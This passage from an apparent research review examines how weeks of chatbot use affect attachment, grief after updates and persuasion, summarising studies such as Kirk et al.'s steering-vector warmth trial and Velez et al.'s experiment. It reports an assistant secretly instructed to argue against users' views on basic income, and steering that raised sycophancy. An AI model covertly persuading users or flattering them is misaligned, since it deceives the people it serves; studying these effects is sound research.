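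In February 2023, Replika's developers removed erotic role-play from the app. Nearly all the participants in Petrova's study were distressed, and many felt that their partner had gone cold. Yet many blamed the company, saw the chatbot as a fellow victim and felt they should stand by it. If commitment depended only on satisfaction, they should have started to leave. This fits the investment model, but the researchers recruited from online communities of Replika users, so people who had quit in disgust would have been much less likely to answer. The sample was also small and mostly male. The survey didn't measure how much each person had invested, so the study can't show that those who had invested more were more loyal.

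Long investment doesn't always keep people using a chatbot. In the interviews by Eom and Renner, the participant who valued what they had taught their companion had also used a separate therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social situations. They deleted it when they realised they could do this on their own, and compared the experience to successful therapy. Another participant used a companion less after getting married, but still liked to check on it, like "a little zoo that lives in my computer". The investment model can explain both cases, since the first person no longer needed the chatbot and the second had found an alternative. But because the model can explain both staying and leaving after the fact, it needs a test that could prove it wrong. These participants came from Reddit communities about AI companions, which probably include few people who gradually stopped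 using companions and lost interest in the subject.

### Ten sessions with a chatbot that remembers

Confiding in a chatbot and being remembered by it might also reinforce each other. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) asked 24 students to talk to a voice chatbot called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. The chatbot stored a summary of each conversation and opened the next one by referring to something the student had said before. After each session, the students rated ten statements on a seven-point scale, two each on familiarity, comfort with disclosure, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment.

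Only comfort with disclosure clearly increased over time, by 0.081 points per session, or about 0.7 points between the first session and the tenth. When a student gave InteLLA a perceived-memory rating one point higher than usual, their comfort with disclosure in the next session was 0.165 points higher, after allowing for its earlier level. Comfort was in turn linked to enjoyment in that same session, at 0.497 points per point. Sumida and colleagues multiply the two to estimate how much perceived memory contributes to later enjoyment by way of disclosure:

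0.165 × 0.497 = 0.082

Memory had almost no direct link to later enjoyment. The researchers conclude that a good memory helps mainly by encouraging people to open up. In interviews, one student described memory as a "springboard" for longer conversations. Another said that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again, they stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice.

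The effect is small, and it may not be about memory. The perceived-memory score was based on two statements, one about whether InteLLA remembered past conversations and one about whether it understood the student. Students also gave higher perceived-memory scores after sessions they had enjoyed. A student having a good week with InteLLA might feel more remembered and talk more freely, even if it recalled no more than before. Every student used the version with memory, so the researchers couldn't compare it with one without it. The study also measured whether students felt comfortable confiding in InteLLA, but not whether what they had confided made it harder to stop using it.

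### A test that could separate progress from investment

No experiment has isolated the effect of a sense of progress or past investment in chatbot use, though a few have come close to testing investment. A longer conversation beforehand made no detectable difference to the effect of De Freitas's curiosity message, but ten extra minutes is a small investment. The five-day DeepMind trial randomly assigned people to a chatbot with or without memory, but the one with memory also had different instructions. In Kirk's four-week trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes. Both trials compared having a memory with not having one, and neither tested how people respond to losing a history they had built up.

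To test the effect of a sense of progress, researchers could offer everyone the same ten short conversations with the same chatbot, for example about getting on better with a difficult colleague. They would randomly assign each person to see nothing beside the chat, a bar with ten empty segments, or a bar with twelve segments, two already filled. Nothing would unlock at the end, and pay would not depend on finishing, so any difference between the groups would come from the display. If the coffee-card results carry over, people with a bar should return at shorter and shorter intervals, and those with the head start should finish soonest. The researchers should also include questions with known answers near the beginning and the end, and have the chatbot get some wrong, because the bar might bring people back more often without making them readier to accept a wrong answer.

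Testing the effect of past investment needs a different design, because deleting people's history would make the chatbot less useful as well as wasting their effort. Researchers could instead have everyone use the same chatbot, with a saved history, for four weeks, then offer them a move to a slightly more accurate one. Only half of the people, chosen at random, would be able to take their history with them. If 30% of that half turned down the move, compared with 40% of the others, the stored history would account for the extra ten percentage points. Fondness, habit or a reluctance to waste the hours already spent might explain the 30%.

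For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group. Only 39% of those who enrolled in the 28-day ChatGPT trial finished it, so the researchers should plan to recruit around 1,800 people. Heavy dropout would harm this study less than most long trials, because the researchers would randomly assign participants to groups only at the end of week four, after most of those likely to quit had left.

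## What happens to liking and attachment after weeks of warm conversation?

Suppose an update makes Dana's chatbot warmer. It starts joking with her, asks how her sister's move went and says it has been looking forward to their talk. She would probably enjoy that for the first week, but after a month she might enjoy it less yet find it harder to give up. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using five versions of a chatbot that differed only in how strongly they sought a relationship.

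### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually occur together, but not always. Some gamblers keep playing long after they have stopped enjoying it, and many people keep checking their phones without getting much pleasure from it.

Fading pleasure is not a bad sign in itself. The excitement of a new friendship also fades, but the friends usually come to understand each other better and benefit from the friendship. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured whether people liked the chatbot, felt it understood them, and were sad to leave it, and whether their mental health and social lives improved.

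### Adding warmth in measured doses

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues made theirs in three steps:

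1. They had language models write thousands of example exchanges, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. The first kind joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the bond. The second kept to business.
2. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta whose activations anyone can edit. By training on the examples, they found a list of numbers that made the first kind of reply more likely when added at layer 31 and the second kind more likely when subtracted.
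3. They multiplied the list by a number, λ, to set the dose:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

If an activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, the result is 2.4 at λ = 1, 2.2 at λ = 0.5 and 1.6 at λ = −1. The same sum applies to every number in the list. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the ordinary Llama. Below, "warm" refers to the two positive doses and "cold" to the two negative ones.

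The researchers steered the chatbot rather than just instructing it to be warm, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that had only been given instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the chatbot as steadily more relationship-seeking as the steering got stronger, and it stayed about as coherent.

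The vector changed the model's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from the model agreeing with users.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dose, topics and whether the chatbot had a memory. Half talked about their health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour. Everyone talked for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation (about 400 per dose), 91% finished the trial. Dropout is therefore much less of a concern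 here than in the 28-day ChatGPT trial.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't assign people to them at random, so comparisons between a month of conversations and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

The sessions were short, paid and compulsory, apart from one permitted absence a week, so how much people used the chatbot could not show whether they wanted more of it or were tired of it. Llama 3.1 was also far less capable than the assistants people use in late 2026. A wittier chatbot with better advice might stay interesting for longer and be harder to leave.

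### The appeal of warmth faded

| Rating, out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold, average over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 5.4 points higher | Warm fell by 0.17 a session, cold rose by 0.19 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Mood after the conversation | 2.9 points more positive | Warm fell by 0.12 a session, cold showed no clear change |
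| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, slightly faster with warm |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, slightly faster with warm |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues emphasise that people got used to the warmth, but this explains only about half of the change. Over the 19 further sessions, the warm versions lost about 3 points (19 × 0.17 = 3.2) and the cold ones gained nearly 4 (19 × 0.19 = 3.6). A company that surveyed users only after their first conversation would overestimate how much they prefer warmth in the long run.

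Emotional topics followed a similar pattern. People rated the chatbot 2.7 points more engaging in the first session when the topics were emotional, but there was no clear difference when averaged over the month. They also rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones. Memory made no detectable difference to any of the three ratings of the chatbot.

Liking, sadness at parting and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate positive dose of warmth, and the full dose put some people off. Commercial chatbots may be approaching the moderate dose. The researchers sent 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.27, about halfway between the ordinary Llama and the moderate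 dose. Single replies can't show how a model behaves over a month of conversation, and the analysis includes no models from 2026.

### Sadder to leave

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Sadness rose over the month with every version, but mostly in the final week, when the conversations were about to stop for good. On the first three Fridays, people knew they would be back on Monday. Their attachment may have grown gradually, or it may have formed early and gone unnoticed until the conversations were about to end. Some may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine.

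Pay and routine were the same for everyone, though, so they can't explain why sadness rose faster with the warm versions. The extra rise was small, about 0.9 points a week. This comes from the statistical model's estimate of 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ and the average gap of 1.5 units between the warm and cold groups.

Feeling understood, by contrast, fell by 1.7 points a week overall and a little faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that relationships with AI create a desire for social interaction without a growing sense of mutual understanding. The trends fit that conclusion, but people still felt better understood by a warm chatbot than by a cold one in week four. By the same calculation, the warm versions had lost only about 2 points of an advantage that averaged 10.

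Sadness is also a narrow measure of attachment. Harvard D3, a research institute, lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, seeking comfort under stress, and drawing enough security from the bond to cope independently. The trial's main measure was one question about distress at separation. Sadness is also different from wanting, since people can be sorry that a holiday is over without wishing to go straight back.

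However, results on other measures were consistent with this. By the end, interest in seeking AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher among people who had talked to a warm version, and 7.4 points higher among those assigned emotional topics. A single session had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. The researchers also asked people each week how willing they were to continue with the study, which might be a more direct measure of wanting, but they plan to publish those results separately.

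Conversation topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points, and emotional topics raised it by 8.6. The gap between emotional and political topics also widened over the month, from 7.2 to 10.1 points for reliance and from 4.2 to 9.3 for comfort with confiding in the chatbot. Part of the reliance gap probably came from how reliance was measured, because one question asked whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and a policy debate gives them less to act on. Even so, Dana's shift from discussing spreadsheets to discussing her marriage may have increased her reliance on the chatbot more than any warmth in its replies did.

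### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants the servers would be shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% chose to do so. They had averaged 65.6 out of 100 on sadness at parting, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately, which suggests the choice reflected some real feeling.

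People may also have said goodbye out of politeness. Among those who had talked to a chatbot only once, 28% said goodbye, so many people say it without any bond. The higher rate after a month is consistent with growing attachment, but people who completed a month of sessions may have been more conscientious to begin with.

People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm chatbot, but also fairly often to the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not differ clearly on average. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal chatbot would respond to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

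### Who came to want it more and like it less?

The averages don't show whether the same people who lost interest in the chatbot also became sadder to leave it. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated the direction of each person's ratings over the month, with engagingness and likeability as liking and sadness at parting as wanting:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
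| Liking rose | 45% | 13% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 19% |

The researchers say the 23% whose liking fell while their sadness rose showed signals of "dependency formation". That label seems too strong. Only the direction of change counted, so the group would include someone whose liking fell and sadness rose by just one point each. The sadness trend is also based on four weekly answers, the last given as the study was ending.

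The group is also smaller than one would expect by chance. Sadness rose for 68% of people (45 + 23) and liking fell for 42% (23 + 19). If the two were unrelated, the share with both would be:

0.68 × 0.42 = 0.29, or 29%

Wanting and liking moved together more often than not. Of the people who came to like the chatbot more, 78% also became sadder to leave it, compared with 55% of those who came to like it less.

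Warmth did make the pattern of falling liking and rising sadness more common. To express how much, the researchers borrow a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

They report a number needed to harm of 20 and an odds ratio of 1.32, which together imply that about 26% of people with a warm version showed the pattern and about 21% of those with a cold one:

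1 / (0.26 − 0.21) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

Out of 1,000 people with a warm chatbot, about 260 would show the pattern, but 210 of them would have shown it with a cold one. One extra person would show it for every 28 who discussed emotional topics instead of political ones, and one for every 12 who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot instead of political topics with a cold one. That last comparison is closer to the difference between a companion app and a reference tool. These figures don't measure harm, since the pattern is at most an early warning of it.

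### Mood, health and beliefs

People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations), a score based mainly on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or to social health (0.05), which covered loneliness and social ties. The confidence intervals make an average effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction unlikely, so this is stronger evidence than a null result from a small study. It doesn't rule out serious harm or great benefit to a few people.

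People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that could have done people more good. This interpretation depends on the comparison with the one-session group, which was not randomized, so the political group's improvement may partly reflect who signed up for a month of conversations.

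Warmth had a larger effect on what people thought the chatbot was. It moved their ratings 14.5 points towards friend on a scale from tool to friend, though most people still placed the chatbot nearer to tool. This shift was visible after one week and then held steady. People who had talked to a warm version also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious, and their belief that these assistants really are conscious was 4.9 points higher.

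Some people became more attached than others, whichever version of the chatbot they used. Heavy AI users reported 11.4 points more sadness at parting and 19.9 points more interest in future companionship than people who had rarely or never used AI. The differences were even larger for people who had liked the idea of a warm AI before the study. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular kinds of people responded more strongly to a warm chatbot with emotional topics, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests. Participants with worse social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging but wanted AI companionship more by the end. That looks like wanting without liking, although lonely people may want company of any kind.

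### Bonding with a plain chatbot

People who already have an AI companion may bond quickly with another chatbot, even one without much personality. *How AI Companionship Develops* asked 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to Study Bot, which ran on GPT-4.1. Its instructions were to be a companion, listen and reply briefly, and it could refer back to earlier sessions.

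After one conversation, attachment to Study Bot was only 0.3 points lower than attachment to the person's own companion, on a seven-point scale. The gap widened to 0.8 points in week two, then narrowed to 0.4 and then 0.2. Most other measures, including engagement, followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that in as few as four sessions, people can develop the kind of relationship with a generic chatbot that they have with their own companion.

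That conclusion is too strong. People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly, so the high scores in week one may reflect how these people see chatbots more than a new bond. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and those who disliked Study Bot may have been the most likely to leave, which would raise the later averages. The study had no comparison group. The researchers fitted a curve to the gap and projected that it would close for most measures after another two to four sessions. But the curve was a parabola, which keeps rising once it has turned upwards, so it could not have shown ratings levelling off below those of the person's own companion.

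These users warmed easily to Study Bot, a new chatbot, but it did not come close to replacing the companion they already had. Two measures hardly changed. At first, people rated Study Bot 0.9 points lower than their own companion on the intensity of the relationship, which included how irreplaceable it was, and the gap was still 0.8 points in week four. They also expected losing access to Study Bot to trouble them less than losing their companion, by about 0.65 points both times.

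### When a companion's personality changes

Users can lose a companion after an update even if the app keeps working. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than any other technology. People aren't always good at predicting their own grief, but two updates showed how users react in practice. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o, a model many of them found warmer, when GPT-5 launched in August 2025.

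*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study, led by De Freitas, of 54,861 posts in Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each product's update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". The share of users who felt this way could be much lower, because people who are upset have more reason to post. The larger rise for Replika fits its role as a companion app, but its update also came without warning, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance.

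*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes an explanation for why an update can feel like a death. Over time, a user forms an idea of what makes their companion itself, such as its humour, its memories and the way it greets them. The user can accept one small change, but if several of the most distinctive features change at once, they may conclude that the original companion no longer exists and that something else is using its name. This would explain why users can grieve even when an update makes the app more capable, but nobody has yet tested the explanation by changing some features and leaving others alone.

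The most extensive comparison of such events is *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It covers 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, message limits and bans on younger users. In 20 cases, the company gave no adequate notice. For 19 of the changes, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for wider shifts in mood.

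Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes to companion apps, and expressions of grief became more intense. Several kinds of distress increased more when a change removed something the relationship depended on. Replika's removal of erotic role-play counted as such a change, even though the companion was still there. The removal of the SpicyChat app from iPhones did not, because users could still reach the same companions on the web.

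Do and colleagues probably overstate the effect of an average update. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, they included only changes that users had already been recorded reacting badly to. Their software also identified distress from patterns of words, and someone who writes that a company "killed" their companion may use the language of a suicidal post without being suicidal. Because they tracked whole communities, they can't tell whether regular members became more distressed or whether distressed people who rarely posted began to post more. Their data stop after two weeks, which is too early to show how long the grief lasted.

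## Do familiarity and warmth make a chatbot more persuasive?

Someone who grieves for a chatbot has evidently formed a bond with it, but may still ignore its opinions. If the bond gave those opinions more weight, a company could use that bond to sell products or win votes. Suppose Dana has talked with a chatbot in the evenings for a year, and it says that a basic income would ease her worries about leaving her job. She might accept this more readily than from a chatbot she had never used.

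The usual reasoning for expecting this has three steps:

1. Repeated use builds trust.
2. People examine a message less critically when they trust its source.
3. The same message therefore persuades them more after months of use than on the first day.

Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, use two older theories to support the idea that familiarity and warmth make a chatbot more persuasive. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people weigh arguments carefully when a decision matters to them, and otherwise rely on cues such as how likeable or trustworthy the source seems. The persuasion knowledge model describes how people respond once they notice that somebody is trying to persuade them. Someone who trusts the source should be less suspicious of its motives. Warmth might reduce suspicion sooner, by making the chatbot seem to be on the user's side.

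The reasoning could fail at any step. People also learn a chatbot's faults as they get to know it, and they may find a sales pitch more annoying from a confidant than from a stranger. They may be so easy to persuade at a first meeting that trust adds little. In Jones's experiments, for instance, most people sided with an advisor that had just been wrong four times.

### Weeks of recipes and debates

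In a study by Ischen and colleagues, 242 people in the Netherlands got a recipe from a scripted chatbot every weekday for three weeks. On days 5, 10 and 15, the chatbot also recommended a lemonade from Belvoir, a little-known brand. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their opinion of the brand and how likely they were to consider buying it, all on seven-point scales.

Trust hardly changed, averaging 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 across three ratings, but opinions of the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91, so growing trust can't explain the rise. The recommendations may have caused it, or people may have come to like a name they kept seeing in questionnaires. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group without recommendations. It may also have missed an early increase in trust, because the first rating came after a week of use. It also couldn't compare frequent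 users with occasional ones, since nearly everyone used the chatbot almost every day, partly to earn a bonus.

At each measurement, people who trusted the chatbot more also liked the brand more, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53. Some people may give high ratings to everything, so the researchers also compared each person with their own average. Those who trusted the chatbot more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15. There was no such link between days 5 and 10, and trust never predicted a later change in willingness to buy. One positive result out of four is modest support for the hypothesis, and something else, such as a week of good dinners, could have raised both ratings.

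Political and social opinions may be harder to shift than opinions about a product such as lemonade. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to one of four language models once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths. Most people who were firmly convinced of their view at the start stayed convinced. Participants who trusted language models more reported that the conversations had changed their opinion more.

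The paper's title implies that trust leads to persuasion, but the researchers didn't vary trust, and they had no comparison group that went without the conversations. They also relied on people's own reports of how much their opinions had changed, and someone who thinks highly of AI may credit it with a change that never happened. The study probably also made people more critical than usual, because early in each conversation it offered them ready-made challenges to send, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?"

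### Trust and checking

Some direct evidence links trust to lower scrutiny. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to check its answer against other sources, particularly sources that didn't use AI. But this is a comparison between people, so it doesn't establish that one person checks less as their trust grows. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking may be a routine with little connection to trust, because a chatbot user can look up a fact in seconds. A user who always checks dates, for example, may keep doing so even after growing fond of the chatbot.

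After the last session of DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people stop noticing bad suggestions. Participants judged AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible, and believed that their bonus depended partly on choosing plausible ones. People whose chatbot had remembered earlier sessions accepted no more impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had no memory. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. Being remembered may have made people more open to reasonable ideas without making them careless. Participants took the test only once, so it can't show whether five days of use had made everyone less careful.

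### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. This fits the idea that use builds trust, but because everyone used the assistant, we can't tell how much trust would have changed without it.

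The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their own view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so once per conversation, in a sentence or two, if the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot in the final survey.

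All three groups earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week. By the end, the secret instruction had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that these shifts would change a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

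The figure of 0.034 is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not the treatment reached them. Of the people with the secretly instructed assistant, 40% never saw it mention basic income. Dropping them from the analysis would spoil the comparison, because people who chat about jobs and money may differ from people who don't, and random assignment balances the groups only if everyone stays in them.

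It is still possible to estimate the effect on those who did see a mention, by assuming that the instruction had no effect on anyone else:

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on exposed people + 0.40 × 0

effect on exposed people = 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057

Velez and colleagues count only conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on these people is 0.068. The assumption behind both figures would be wrong if, for example, the instruction also slanted answers about poverty that never mentioned basic income.

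Even 0.068 is only about a fifth of 0.36, so low exposure explains just part of the difference. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up over time.

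People who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. This difference is in the hypothesized direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Some people evidently noticed the slant, since the group whose assistant had the secret instruction rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and used it about as often.

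Velez and colleagues also ran two other tests, one on social media and one with newly recruited people:

| What people did | Chatbot | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of ordinary use, with secret arguments about basic income | The assistant they had been using | 0.034 |
| An assigned discussion of social media, with secret arguments in its favour | The assistant they had been using | 0.17 |
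| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | A separate chatbot in the final survey | 0.36 |
| One persuasive conversation about basic income, with newly recruited people | A chatbot new to them | 0.56 or 0.82, depending on the model |

The people whose views changed most had never used the assistant, so a chatbot can be very persuasive without familiarity. This doesn't show that familiarity makes a chatbot less persuasive, because the rows also differ in who took part and how the chatbot argued. The effect of the social media discussion had fallen to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

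The experiment was designed to compare secret persuasion with open persuasion, so it is a weak test of the hypothesis about trust. Everyone had used the assistant for the same length of time. Nobody tried to create an emotional bond, and the subject was a policy that few Americans have strong feelings about, very different from a decision about Dana's marriage. The assistant also had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. A companion that could raise a subject at any time would have many more chances to persuade, but its users would also be more likely to notice.

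### Warmth in a single conversation

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot that argued openly. The study asked 407 people in the UK to judge a flood-protection budget for an invented city. Participants read a recommendation from experts, approved or rejected it, and rated their confidence in the experts out of 100. They then talked to the chatbot, which presented the experts' risk estimates as exaggerated, and answered both questions again.

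Everyone got the same arguments, but the researchers randomly varied two features of the assistant's style. One was warmth, which meant praising participants' questions and using emojis. The other, which the researchers call contextualisation, meant framing explanations in terms of participants' own work, studies or hobbies. Half the participants got each feature, so some got both and some got neither. The assistant with neither feature reduced confidence in the experts most. Either feature alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, but with both it was roughly as persuasive as with neither.

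Perhaps the praise and personal references looked like sales techniques, or the emojis made the assistant seem less competent. But the effects of warmth and contextualisation were smaller than the study could reliably detect, and neither was significant once the researchers controlled for the answers' length and readability. The result on decisions is clearer. In every group, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, so the assistant was highly persuasive whether it was warm or not.

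Participants noticed both features, but neither raised their trust. Trust was related to persuasion in a strange way. Each extra point of competence-based trust on a seven-point scale went with a loss of confidence in the experts that was 3.48 points larger, and each extra point of emotional trust with one that was 2.94 points smaller. These figures hold the other kind of trust constant. Someone a point higher on both would differ by very little:

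3.48 − 2.94 = 0.54 points out of 100

Yazan and colleagues' results do not show that affection protects people from persuasion. The two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, at about 0.77, and a statistical model can easily give opposite signs to two measures that overlap so much. The researchers also measured trust after people had decided, so some people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had just convinced them.

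A study of charity chatbots also suggests that making a chatbot more trusted won't necessarily make it more persuasive, even where trust and persuasion go together among users. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and whether they appealed to emotion or reason. The chatbot's overall personality had no clear effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to give more after talking to them, perhaps because the conversations had made them feel worse. Yet a person's trust in their chatbot also helped predict whether they donated.

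Facts have had a clearer effect on opinions than rapport has. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Models that had instructions to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. (The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.)

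Getting people to act may be different. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies for getting people to sign a real petition. Supplying facts about the issue had the smallest effect, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies had the largest, at 23.7 points. Stirring people's emotions raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, but those emotions were about causes such as nuclear disarmament, which can move people even if they feel nothing for the chatbot.

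Two small studies suggest that rapport could make a chatbot more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people discussed a subject with one AI agent that argued a case and another that responded to it. Their attitudes changed most when the second agent accepted the argument and the session had included an icebreaker. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people moved towards a chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) when it secretly adapted to their bodily signals, compared with 12 of 46 (26%) when it did not adapt. A chatbot that responds well to someone's state may be more convincing, but this is different from a bond, and neither study gave people months to form one.

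### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows that emotional engagement makes a chatbot more persuasive. They give some reason to doubt that a friendly tone adds much in a single conversation, but they can't rule out that a bond formed over months would, because none of them created such a bond and then measured its effect on persuasion.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that researchers can randomly vary a chatbot's warmth for a month and measure the resulting attachment. The missing experiment would add a persuasion test at the end. Participants would spend four weeks talking with a warm or plain chatbot about subjects unrelated to the test. Their chatbot would then openly argue for something new, using the same neutral wording for everyone so that any difference came from the preceding weeks rather than the argument's tone. Another group would hear the argument from a chatbot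 they had never used. If the plain chatbot persuaded its regular users more than new users, familiarity would be the likely reason. If the warm chatbot persuaded its regular users even more, that would be evidence that emotional engagement also has an effect.

The researchers would need to measure trust before presenting the argument, which Yazan and colleagues did not do. They could also include a few false claims and record who looked them up, to see whether trust had lowered scrutiny. The test should cover a personal decision as well as a policy. It should also measure actions as well as opinions, because in the petition experiments the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Existing research is inconsistent about what to measure, and the seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used six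 kinds of outcome between them, from attitude change to compliance.

The experiment would also have to be large. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the warm and plain groups would be less than a third of the effect of the open conversation about basic income. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 1,568

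Measuring opinions beforehand could considerably reduce the number of participants needed. Without that reduction, the warm and plain groups together would be about as large as Velez's entire experiment.

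## Does long use help or harm wellbeing?

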